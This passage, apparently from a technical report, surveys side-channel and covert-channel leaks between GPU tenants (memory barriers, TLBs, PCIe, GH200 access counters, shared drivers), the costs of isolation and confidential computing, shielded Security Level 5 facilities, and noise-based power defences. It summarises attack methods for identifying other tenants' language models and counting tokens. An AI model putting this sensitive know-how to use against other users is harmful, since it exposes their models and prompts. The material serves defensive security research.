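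Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released a driver for that combination when they wrote the paper. Encrypting the victim's memory would not by itself hide when kernels start, so there is no obvious reason it would stop the attack.

They propose two defences, but they did not measure how well either works or how much it would cost:

- **Extra barriers.** The victim could rent a second instance and use it to issue barriers at random times. This takes up hardware that could otherwise do useful work. Adding barriers to the victim's own program would avoid the second instance, but barriers slow reads and writes much more within an instance than across instances.
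- **Fewer kernels.** The victim could combine many short kernels into a few long ones, leaving fewer launches to detect. This would take a lot of engineering, especially for programs that depend on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of a fix for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly, which makes the signal weaker relative to the noise. An attacker might still recover the weaker signal by averaging over the many similar steps in generating a long answer.

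### Address translation

Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations in memory. It keeps recent translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). NVIDIA GPUs have three levels of TLB, and all the compute units share the last one.

In 2023, researchers found that MIG did not partition the last-level TLB on Ampere GPUs, such as the A100. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) explains that sharing the TLB can improve performance by giving more space to whichever instance needs it. But the instances can then evict each other's translations, which makes Prime+Probe possible again.

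The 2023 attack identified which image-recognition network a victim was using. Gu and colleagues say it worked only while the victim was loading the network. They cite NVIDIA's statement that Hopper mitigates the TLB leak, but do not report testing that claim.

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack on NVIDIA's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU. In the version studied, each machine has its own portion of GPU memory, but the machines take turns on the compute units. A victim's address translations can remain in the TLB after its turn ends, so the attacker can look for them during its own turn.

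The attacker has to fill the TLB first, which was difficult on the A10 GPU they used. The last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries, and each entry covers 16 neighbouring pages. With the usual 2-megabyte pages, being able to fill any chosen set takes:

$$256 \times 8 \times 16 \times 2\ \text{MB} = 64\ \text{GB}$$

A virtual machine on an A10 typically has only 4 to 12 gigabytes of GPU memory. Jin and colleagues worked within this limit by allocating memory through a graphics interface, which uses 64-kilobyte pages, and then importing it into their computing program. This reduced the memory they needed to 2 gigabytes.

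The attack identified the websites another customer visited on a virtual desktop, with up to 91% accuracy. It also revealed hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. The researchers did not demonstrate it on neural networks. NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would have better TLB isolation.

This attack did not use MIG, but it could matter for some MIG systems. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* describes GPUs on which several virtual machines take turns within one instance. The partition doesn't separate those machines, so they may be exposed to TLB attacks and to Kim and colleagues' time-slice attack, although neither team tested this arrangement.

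### The link to the host

MIG instances share the PCIe link's bandwidth. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues split an A100 into seven instances and copied data from the host to one of them. As more of the other instances started copying data, the time for each copy rose almost linearly.

A sender can therefore signal to another instance by copying data for a 1 and pausing for a 0. The receiver keeps copying a small block and times each copy. Miao and colleagues made the channel faster by using smaller blocks:

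| Sender's block | Receiver's block | Bits per second | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | 1 MB | 93 | 2.2% |
| 8 MB | 64 KB | 1,500 | 3.1% |
| 2 MB | 16 KB | 6,800 | 3.3% |

PCIe traffic also revealed which language model a victim was running. The victim kept some of the model's weights in the host's memory and fetched them as needed, a technique called weight offloading. The attacker read the GPU's PCIe traffic every 20 milliseconds through an NVIDIA function that needs no administrator rights. A classifier then identified which of 12 models was running with 93.75% accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing.

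We can infer little about most MIG tenants from this result. The 12 models included BERT, GPT-2 and T5-small, which are small enough to fit in a 10-gigabyte instance without offloading. Once a model is in GPU memory, a query sends very little over PCIe. Gu and colleagues point out that the attack is then difficult, whereas their own still works, and that other PCIe devices also create noise. The attack is more relevant to training, which regularly loads new data, and to models too large for their instance.

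Giving each instance a fixed share of the PCIe bandwidth would remove this contention, but an instance could no longer use bandwidth that its neighbours left idle. Miao and colleagues suggest adjusting the traffic dynamically to reduce the performance loss, but did not build such a system. Fixed shares might not stop the attack on language models, because the attacker could still read the traffic counter. NVIDIA acknowledged receiving Miao and colleagues' report in February 2024.

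*Veiled Pathways* also demonstrates channels that use a GPU's video and image processors or its memory clock under Multi-Process Service (MPS). MIG assigns the video and image processors to separate instances, which should block those channels. The memory-clock channel carried only 0.5 bits per second on a desktop GPU, and the researchers did not test it under MIG.

### Memory shared with the host processor

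NVIDIA's GH200 combines a Hopper GPU and a 72-core processor in one module. A fast link lets the GPU read the processor's memory directly, which helps when a model or its key-value cache is too large for GPU memory. To speed up repeated reads, the GPU counts how often it uses each region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the relevant 64-kilobyte page into GPU memory.

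Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two leaks in this process. One comes from the counters, which all MIG instances share. There are only 256, in eight sets of 32, and each tracks a 2-megabyte region. If a program uses too many regions in the same set, the GPU reassigns a counter and loses its count.

This allows an attack similar to Prime+Probe. The receiver reads one of its own pages 254 times, waits, and reads it twice more. If the sender has done nothing, the count reaches 256 and the page moves. If the sender has read enough other regions to take over the counter, the page stays. The receiver can tell whether the page moved because reads from GPU memory are faster. It then starts again with a new page, since the old one may have moved.

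The sender and receiver must use the same set, but sets are determined by physical addresses, which ordinary programs can't see. The researchers worked out the layout with a modified driver. They then found that a real attacker could avoid the problem by requesting memory in blocks of 512 megabytes. Each block contains 256 regions of 2 megabytes, which together cover all the counters.

Between two MIG instances, the channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two sets raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. At the faster rate, sending the 7-billion-weight model would take less than three months, ignoring errors.

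The other leak comes from the driver. MIG instances on the GH200 run in separate containers but share one copy of the driver. The driver handles requests to move pages in the same queue as other memory events, so activity in one instance can delay a page move in another. The attacker measures this delay by counting how many reads it can make before its page moves, normally 20 to 30. Used as a covert channel, the delay carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but the channel worked in only about half of the runs.

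Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained classifiers on both signals:

| What the attacker identified | Signal | Possible answers | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sample programs | Driver delay | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language models | Driver delay | 20 | 93.7% |
| Programs running only on the processor | Driver delay | 25 | 89.0% |
| Numerical GPU programs | Counters | 10 | 94.5% |

For the counter result, the researchers changed the victim programs to use host memory, because a victim that keeps everything in GPU memory would not affect the counters. The driver attack does not require the victim to use host memory.

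The result for processor programs is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to a lock that stops the driver from reading a process's memory map while the process changes it. But they describe the delay as coming from threads within the same process, which does not explain how one tenant's program would delay another's page moves. Another shared part of the driver or operating system may be responsible.

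The language-model attack partly transferred to a different machine. A classifier trained on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, identified the right model 72% of the time on a GH200 from the cloud company Lambda, which ran different software versions. This test is useful because many side-channel studies profile and attack the same machine. However, the classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which an attacker who started monitoring later would miss.

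They also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They ran 20 prompts, one at a time, and looked for the pattern that appears when the program shuts down. A commercial service usually keeps its model running between requests, so the attack would probably need a different signal there.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the findings a security issue. It described the leakage as coarse and said untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack does not require shared NVLink. Their threat model assumes that customers share a driver, which a provider can avoid by giving each customer a whole machine.

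They suggest giving each instance its own counters and isolating its use of the driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine a separate driver, but it does not yet support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Even with that support, the drivers would share a manager on the host, and delays there might leak similar information.

The counter attack is unlikely to work on most ordinary GPU servers. *Ember* (2026) reports that other NVIDIA GPUs also have about 256 access counters, but the driver does not use them to move pages by default. The driver also discards the counters' notifications when the operating system uses 4-kilobyte pages, the default for Linux on Intel and AMD processors.

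### Known leaks by resource

The table covers the resources in this section and the board's power sensor, which tenants in different MIG instances can also read.

| Resource | Does MIG divide it? | Attack shown | GPU generation | Status of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the L2 cache | Yes | No evictions by a neighbour's reads or writes; closing a program flushes the whole cache | Hopper | No fix announced for the flush |
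| Memory barriers | No | Language model, answer length | Hopper; covert channel only on Ampere | NVIDIA says Blackwell weakens the signal; no details for Hopper |
| Last-level TLB | Not on Ampere | Image network during loading | Ampere | NVIDIA says Hopper mitigates it |
| TLB shared by virtual machines in turn | Attack did not use MIG | Websites, hidden opponents in a game | Ampere | Not a bug, according to NVIDIA; better isolation in newer GPUs |
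| PCIe link | No | Language model with weight offloading | Ampere | No fix announced |
| Page-access counters | No | Covert channel, type of numerical program | Hopper, in the GH200 | Not a security issue, according to NVIDIA |
| Driver shared by containers | No | Language model, number of tokens | Hopper, in the GH200 | Not a security issue, according to NVIDIA |
| Board power sensor | No | User's approximate age | Ampere | NVIDIA advises turning telemetry off for sensitive uses |

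## What isolation costs

Isolation stops a workload from sharing resources with other parties, starting with the cache, then the GPU, then the server, and finally the air and power lines around the building. The usual drawback is idle capacity, because hardware reserved for one customer sits unused when that customer has no work for it. Sharing has a drawback too, because the contention that gives an attacker a signal also slows the victim down.

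### Dividing the cache

CATalyst, which Fangfei Liu and colleagues presented in 2016, protects the last-level cache of Intel processors against attacks such as Prime+Probe. It uses Cache Allocation Technology, a feature Intel designed to make performance more predictable by reserving parts of the cache for chosen programs. The feature allows only a handful of partitions, too few for every customer to have one, so CATalyst makes just two. One works like an ordinary cache. In the other, software locks customers' sensitive memory pages in place, so no program can evict them and reading them doesn't evict anyone else's data.

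The method's designers measured very little slowdown, which makes sense for encryption code that needs only a few pages of memory. It should also protect the library functions that *Cache Telepathy* monitored. It cannot protect a large network's weights, because they do not fit in the cache, and it does not reduce leakage through memory traffic or power use.

In *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper*, Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) measured how much two programs slow each other down when they share a GPU's cache. They ran two copying programs on an H100, each on its own compute units. With 8 megabytes of input each, all the data fit in the 50-megabyte L2 cache and neither program slowed down. With 16 megabytes each, the inputs and outputs came to 64 megabytes, and the programs ran up to 2.15 times slower. At that rate, running them one after the other would be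 faster than running them together. With more than 26 megabytes each, the slowdown fell to about 12%, because each program's data no longer fit in the cache even when it ran alone.

Splitting the cache in half would stop the two programs from affecting each other, but it would not restore their speed in the 16-megabyte case, because each needs 32 megabytes and would get 25. Language models lose less from a smaller cache, since they read most of their weights from main memory anyway.

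### Renting a slice, a GPU or a server

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) stops ordinary cache attacks but not leaks through memory barriers, the PCIe link and the board's power sensor. Its main cost comes from rounding up to whole slices of the GPU. A customer whose job needs 2.2 of the seven compute slices has to rent three, which wastes 0.8 of a slice, or 27% of the compute rented.

Dedicated devices waste more. A job that keeps a GPU 30% busy costs 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, as much per unit of work as it would at full use. The 2.2-slice job is close to this case, since it needs 31% of the chip:

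| Arrangement | Slices paid for | Cost per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal sharing, with no waste | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Three-slice MIG instance | 3 | 1.4 |
| Half of a GPU that fits only two such instances | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Whole GPU | 7 | 3.2 |
| Whole server with eight GPUs | 56 | 25 |

The third row applies to the A100, where a three-slice instance comes with half the memory. Two instances use up all the memory, so the seventh compute slice stays idle. The provider has to recover the cost of that slice.

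These ratios hold only if other customers could use the idle part, and utilisation figures are a poor guide to whether they could. Elvinger and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's standard utilisation reading measures the share of time during which at least one kernel is running, however little of the chip it uses. They also cite Microsoft, which measured less than 10% compute utilisation on an A100 generating text with Llama 3 8B. Ten such models could not share one GPU at full speed, because text generation depends mostly on how fast the chip can read memory.

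Elvinger and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on the H100. At the 90th percentile, a token took 14.2 milliseconds when the model had all 132 compute units and 16.9 milliseconds when it had 64, so giving up about half the compute units slowed the model by only 19%. But when a copying program ran on the other 68 units, the time rose to 22 milliseconds, because the two programs competed for memory. MIG would prevent this interference by giving each program its own memory channels. The model could then no longer use the other program's idle channels, so a half-size instance would probably slow it by more than 19%.

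Another test used two copies of a small arithmetic program, each of which filled only 6.25% of the GPU's thread slots. When the copies ran together, each took 1.73 times as long as it did alone, so sharing the GPU completed about 16% more work per hour than running them in turn. For jobs like these, dedicating the GPU to one job at a time loses much less throughput than you would expect from the low utilisation.

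Giving each customer a whole GPU closes these leaks, but customers may still share NVLink and the host's memory. Giving each customer a whole server ends that sharing too, so the remaining observers are the operator, anyone watching the network and anyone with physical access.

The cost of giving each customer whole servers depends mainly on how many GPUs the customer needs. If servers have eight GPUs, a customer who needs nine has to rent 16 and wastes 44% of them. One who needs 81 rents 88 and wastes 8%. A company that trains large models on thousands of servers gets this level of isolation almost free, whereas someone running one small model on a single GPU pays for seven they don't need.

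### Why encryption does not hide timing or power

A customer with a whole server still has to trust its operator. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) states that confidential computing on the H100 requires a processor with its own protected environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that supports the feature.

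The processor encrypts data before sending it over the PCIe link, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Yang, Sonji and Jog explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that the H100 does not encrypt its own main memory, because the memory sits inside the GPU's package. The compute units process the same numbers in the same order as they would without encryption, so the transistors switch in the same way and the power draw still depends on the work and the data.

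Confidential mode also barely changes timing. In tests on an H100, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary kernels took 0.48% longer on average. Performance hardly suffers, but a neural network also keeps its characteristic sequence of long and short kernels.

Encrypting transfers with AES-GCM hides the content of each message but not its length or when it was sent. The messages pass through a buffer that the hypervisor manages, so an operator could in principle count and time them. If the program copies each new token back to the host separately, the number of copies could reveal the length of the answer.

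*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode disables kernel profiling and the usual fine-grained timers to prevent leaks. Asad and Grunseid could still read the GPU's global clock, and an outside observer can use a separate clock. Yang and colleagues state that side channels remain possible. NVIDIA's security model does not cover them, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

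### Measured overheads of confidential computing

The slowdown from isolation ranges from almost nothing to more than fortyfold, depending on how often the GPU communicates with the host or with other GPUs.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on a rented H100. They report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of throughput in confidential mode. Measured against normal operation, the baseline used throughout the table, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

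| Workload | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 7 billion weights | 1 H100 | 15.0% fewer tokens; first token takes 22% longer | Wang and colleagues |
| Inference, 30 billion weights | 1 H100 | 17.5% fewer tokens; first token takes 28% longer | Wang and colleagues |
| Training image classifiers, 64 images at a time | 1 H100 | 24% lower throughput | Yang and colleagues |
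| Training image classifiers, 1,024 images at a time | 1 H100 | 7.3% lower throughput | Yang and colleagues |
| Inference, standard software | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% fewer tokens | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, adapted software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% fewer tokens, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, large mixture-of-experts model | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% to 3.6% fewer tokens | Asad and Grunseid |
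| Training large language models | 8 B200s | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. But they also published the high ones and explained the difference.

The host has to send an encrypted command each time it gives the GPU work. On the B200, this increased the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. vLLM, a common inference program, made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, so the delays added about 2.3 milliseconds per step, increasing the total from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

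Developers can reduce this slowdown by recording a sequence of kernels in advance and submitting it as one unit, called a CUDA graph. In a test program that imitated a language model, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The operator should also have fewer events to time, because there are fewer submissions. The GPU still runs the kernels inside the graph one after another, so their pattern may remain visible in its power use.

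The 34% to 39% loss has another cause. SGLang, the program used in that test, normally copies each new token to the host while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch moved the copy to a separate worker and cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential computing.

Large batches help because the fixed overhead of each step is spread over more requests. Longer answers also help, because prefill, which needs heavy encrypted traffic between the GPUs, becomes a smaller part of the total. On eight B200s, the mixture-of-experts model lost about 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

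Average figures can hide how much confidential mode slows a system under heavy load. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running at once and raised that number until throughput stopped growing. In confidential mode, the 30-billion-parameter model levelled off at 0.84 completed requests per second, with 32 running at once. Without it, the model reached 1.01 per second, with 40 running at once. At 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. The researchers suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity.

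Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode, because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 gigabytes per second without encryption and 3.5 with it. At those speeds, a 14-gigabyte model would take 0.3 seconds to load normally and 4 seconds in confidential mode. In another of their tests, the encrypted link carried about 10 gigabytes per second, which would cut the time to 1.4 seconds. The delay matters for a service that often switches between models, but hardly at all for one that loads a model once and keeps it in GPU memory.

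Confidential computing most slows programs that let the GPU fetch data from the host on demand. In Yang and colleagues' tests, on-demand fetching made kernels 5.3 times slower on average without confidential computing and 189 times slower with it. This method may therefore be impractical under confidential computing for models too large for GPU memory.

Training on several GPUs adds another source of delay. Each GPU processes different examples, and the GPUs then combine their results, usually by passing data around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, a ring exchange takes $2(n-1)$ steps, or six for four GPUs. At every step, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends, decrypt what it receives and check that nobody has altered it.

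Lee, Wang and colleagues found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average in confidential mode. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, took 41.6 times as long because the software exchanged results in many small messages. Combining them into larger messages reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. The 10% to 13% slowdown on eight B200s is much smaller, probably in part because these Blackwell GPUs have built-in encryption for NVLink, but the two studies also used different models and software.

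### Fixed power limits

Tenants on separate GPUs may still draw on the same power budget. Operators usually give each component a fixed limit. *Power Sloshing in Compound Servers for Large-Scale AI Inference Workloads* (Cho, Stojkovic and colleagues) describes servers at Meta that allow 1 kilowatt for each of eight GPUs and 300 watts for the processor. In more than 60% of Meta's inference servers, some GPUs left 20% to 40% of their allowance unused.

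Moving spare power to components that need it would make better use of the supply, but it could also create a side channel. If a tenant's GPU is short of power and receives whatever its neighbour doesn't use, the tenant's programs will run faster when the neighbour is idle, and the tenant can detect this by timing them. Fixed power limits for each tenant would prevent this, but the power sensor would still record changes in consumption below the limit.

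Cho and colleagues built a controller that shares power between the GPU and the processor. It checks the GPU's utilisation every 100 milliseconds, lowers the clock frequency one step at a time when utilisation is below a target, and returns to full speed at once when demand rises. When power was short, the server did up to 1.83 times as much work per watt with the controller as with fixed limits. The gain was largest under the tightest limits. They ran these tests on a server with a single GPU, so the results do not measure how much several tenants would gain by sharing.

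When power was plentiful, the controller saved energy by running the chips more slowly. Consumption fell by 11% for one of Meta's ranking models and by 8% for two others. For the first model, the share of time intervals with unacceptable delays rose from 4% to 5%. A more aggressive setting saved 24% but raised that share to 14%. These savings don't require moving power from one component to another, so an operator could probably keep most of them under fixed limits for each tenant. It would lose the extra work per watt when power is scarce.

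### Turning telemetry off

NVIDIA advises turning telemetry off for sensitive workloads, but Meta's controller could not work without it. Cho and colleagues chose utilisation as the controller's input because the server has no information about which service it is running or how many requests are arriving. Elvinger and colleagues report that many of the schedulers that decide which jobs can share a GPU rely on similar readings.

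Developers lose information too. Some inference software times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest. Asad and Grunseid warn that these choices are unreliable in confidential mode, because the usual timers can even return negative durations. The patched version of SGLang uses the GPU's global clock instead. Isolation would also deprive outside inspectors of power readings, which could help them check what sort of work a data centre is doing.

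An operator can avoid most of these losses by hiding the readings from tenants while keeping its own access. That should stop a neighbouring tenant from using whole-device power to identify a model or estimate a user's age, but it doesn't protect against the operator.

Slowing the readings is a difficult compromise, because a rate that is useful for managing power is probably high enough to reveal something about the workload. Meta's controller needs ten readings per second, while the *Energon* attack identified model families with about seven. The comparison is inexact because the controller reads utilisation and the attack read power and temperature.

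### Shielded buildings and Security Level 5

Someone outside the server can still pick up its radio emissions or measure the power lines. The US government calls protection against such leaks TEMPEST. Even the military doesn't require it at every site. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a US defence checklist, covers all sites abroad but only selected ones in the mainland United States, depending on their location and the classification of the data.

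RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security for AI developers in 2024. The highest, Security Level 5, is for systems that could plausibly withstand attacks by the world's most capable states. In March 2026, a task force of security specialists published the first draft of a standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

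The draft requires TEMPEST protection for every room that contains systems with network access to the protected models:

- **Radio shielding.** The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them, and those must be shielded and impossible to open.
- **Power conditioning.** Dedicated equipment keeps an attacker from learning about the computation through the power lines.
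- **Wired equipment only.** Staff must remove or disable all wireless functions.
- **Shielded racks.** Systems that handle the weights sit in enclosures that meet a specification of the National Security Agency.

As far as possible, builders have to plan for these measures from the start. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided which TEMPEST zone classification should apply, or how to isolate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

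The shielding itself may be fairly cheap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that it would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's price. The sheet steel would cost only a few hundred dollars. Most of the money would go on power filters and perhaps radio jammers and monitors.

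This is a rough estimate from three weeks of research, and it excludes guards and inspections. It also allows for some leakage, in the range of kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years. MIRI designed the system to stop a data centre's owner from secretly communicating in breach of an international agreement. But an owner who wants to protect the data centre's own secrets might need to block even leaks this slow, because they could still carry an encryption key.

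Power filters have to let through the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and commercial TEMPEST filters typically pass signals in the kilohertz range too. They should block the much faster signals that attackers use to recover weights. But the slow rise and fall in power as a cluster starts a job, or moves from one phase of training to another, would pass through. MIRI suggests adding noise to the power lines to mask the signals that the filters let through.

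A complete Security Level 5 facility costs far more than its shielding because it also needs guards, vetted staff, networks cut off from the outside, and chips with security features that manufacturers do not yet offer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably won't be built without government support. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

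Private companies have limited reason to pay for this themselves. IAPS, a policy institute, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that they will probably underinvest because they don't bear the full consequences of a breach, which could include harm to national security. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough control of emissions outside classified settings. In July 2026, participants in a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, discussed the Level 5 draft alongside a RAND standard for Level 3 (NIST, 2026).

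A shielded building makes no sense for most customers. Their models are worth too little, and the most likely observer is another customer on the same machine, a risk that a dedicated server would remove. The expense is easier to justify for a government or a developer whose models are strategically important, especially in a new building, since IAPS notes that security features cost less to include at the start than to add later. Even these developers may have more urgent needs, because the published attacks with probes and antennas cannot yet recover a frontier model's weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that no company had reached even Security Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees.

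## Random noise and complementary noise

A defender who can't isolate a workload can try to hide it with artificial activity. Random noise is independent of the victim's activity. Complementary noise compensates for changes in that activity, so that the combined signal stays close to a constant or to a pattern unrelated to the secret. Most of the research is about power consumption, but the arithmetic also applies to timing and any other signal that an attacker can measure repeatedly.

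### Why random noise averages out

Suppose a GPU draws either 300 W or 600 W at one point in a computation, depending on a secret. The defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The attacker has learned both power levels and the average noise by profiling. The attacker then records $N$ traces, lines them up, averages the readings at that point and guesses the higher level if the average is above the midpoint.

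Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If the two levels are $\Delta$ apart, the attacker guesses wrong only when the averaged noise exceeds $\Delta/2$ in the wrong direction. The error rate is therefore:

$$\text{error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the upper tail of the normal curve, the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. $Q(0)$ is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. With a gap of 300 W, the error rates are:

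| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 trace | 4 traces | 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 6.7% | 0.13% | Practically zero |
| 300 W | 31% | 16% | 0.00003% |
| 3,000 W | 48% | 46% | 31% |

To make the attacker wrong 31% of the time, a defender needs noise with a standard deviation of 300 W against one trace and 3,000 W against 100 traces. No current GPU could produce 3,000 W of noise. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives the power limit of NVIDIA's GB200 as 1,200 W per GPU. Even noise that jumped at random between zero and 1,200 W would have a standard deviation of only 600 W, and it would leave no power for the job.

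Doubling the noise makes the attacker collect four times as many traces. That is usually a bad trade for the defender, who has to generate the noise all the time, while the attacker only has to wait longer. The noise also uses a lot of power, because a dummy program can add to the power draw but can't reduce it. If the noise is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a standard deviation of 300 W requires a maximum of about 1,040 W and adds 520 W on average.

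An attacker can sometimes average out the noise from a single trace. If the noise changes every millisecond and the secret affects power for 60 ms, the trace contains 60 separate noise values. Slower noise gives the attacker fewer values to average, but noise that stays at one level for a whole run only moves the trace up or down, and the attacker can still recognise its shape.

*Maya*, by Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, tested random changes on an Intel processor. Software kept picking new values for the clock frequency, the share of time the processor had to sit idle and the amount of dummy work, and held each choice for a random time. An attacker's classifier, trained on traces recorded with this defence running, correctly identified which of 11 programs was running in 94% of cases, compared with 9% for guessing. Each program's phases stayed visible because the changes didn't affect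 all kinds of work equally. A lower clock frequency, for example, has a different effect on a program that is calculating than on one that is waiting for memory.

Random noise is most useful when the attacker has only one brief chance to observe the secret, as with a user's prompt. It only delays an attacker who wants the model's weights or architecture.

### Filling in the gaps

Complementary noise reduces the signal itself. At each moment, the defender adds the difference between a target and the victim's own power:

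$$n(t) = \text{target} - \text{signal}(t)$$

Suppose a job draws 300 W for 60 ms while it waits for data, then 600 W for 40 ms while it computes, and repeats this cycle. A dummy program that adds 300 W during each wait would keep the total at 600 W. This would raise average power from 420 W to 600 W, so each cycle would use 43% more energy.

The target has to be at least as high as the job's peak, because complementary noise can only add activity. A defender can lower the peak by slowing the job down, which takes more time instead of more energy. Alternatively, a battery or capacitor that charges during the waits and discharges during the peaks could hold the supply at 420 W with hardly any wasted energy, but it hides the swings only from someone measuring on the supply side of it.

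In practice, the cancellation is never perfect. If the dummy program cancels 95% of the 300 W swing, 15 W remains. The number of traces an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the swing, so it rises by a factor of $(300/15)^2$, or 400. If the background noise has a standard deviation of 100 W, an attacker who needed four traces to reach an error rate of 0.13% would now need 1,600. To get the same protection from random noise, the defender would have to raise that standard deviation to 2,000 W.

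A factor of 400 protects a secret very well if the chip processes it only once, but it may not protect a repeating job for long. The job in the example repeats every 100 ms, so an attacker who can align the cycles would have 1,600 of them in less than three minutes.

A delay causes a different kind of leak. Suppose the dummy program needs 5 ms to measure the job's power and adjust. Whenever the job changes level, the dummy program is still filling the previous gap:

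| Time in the cycle | Job | Dummy work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 60 ms | 300 W | 300 W | 600 W |
| 60 to 65 ms | 600 W | 300 W | 900 W |
| 65 to 100 ms | 600 W | 0 W | 600 W |
| 100 to 105 ms | 300 W | 0 W | 300 W |

The total is flat 90% of the time, but a spike marks the start of every computation and a dip marks the end, so the attacker still learns that the job computes for 40 ms and waits for 60. A slow sensor that averages over 20 ms still reveals some of this, because a reading that contains the whole spike is 675 W and one that contains the whole dip is 525 W. Attackers use timing like this to tell neural networks apart or to count the tokens in an answer.

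### Targets that vary at random

Maya, which Pothukuchi and colleagues presented in 2021, tries to solve the delay problem by continually changing the target instead of holding it constant. This fills the trace with steps unrelated to the program, which makes the program's own steps hard to pick out.

The target combines a wave with random noise:

$$P_{\text{target}}(t) = P_0 + a\sin(2\pi f t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

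Maya repeatedly picks new random values for the base level $P_0$, the wave's height $a$, its frequency $f$, and the mean and spread of the noise $\varepsilon$, and holds them for between 0.12 and 2.4 seconds. Programs spend much of their time in loops, which produce regular rhythms in a power trace. An attacker can find these rhythms by splitting the trace into its frequencies. The wave therefore adds false rhythms, and the noise spreads power over many other frequencies.

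Maya also has to make the computer follow the target. A simple controller would measure the gap between the target and the actual power and add that much dummy work. By the time the dummy work starts, the program's own power has changed, so the controller keeps missing. Maya uses feedback control, an engineering method that also takes earlier errors into account:

$$x_{T+1} = A x_T + B e_T, \qquad u_T = C x_T + D e_T$$

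The error $e_T$ is the gap between the target and the measured power at step $T$. The state $x_T$ is a list of 11 numbers that summarises past errors, and $u_T$ holds the new settings for clock frequency, idle time and dummy work. Pothukuchi and colleagues found the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ by running four programs, changing the three settings and recording how power responded. Maya repeats the calculation every 20 ms, and each calculation takes less than a microsecond. Maya can reduce power as well as add to it, because it can force idle time and lower the clock frequency.

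The researchers compared three defences on three machines. In each case, the attacker trained a classifier on traces recorded with the defence running. The figures are the share of correct answers:

| What the attacker had to identify | Guessing | Random changes | Constant target | Varying target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 11 programs | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
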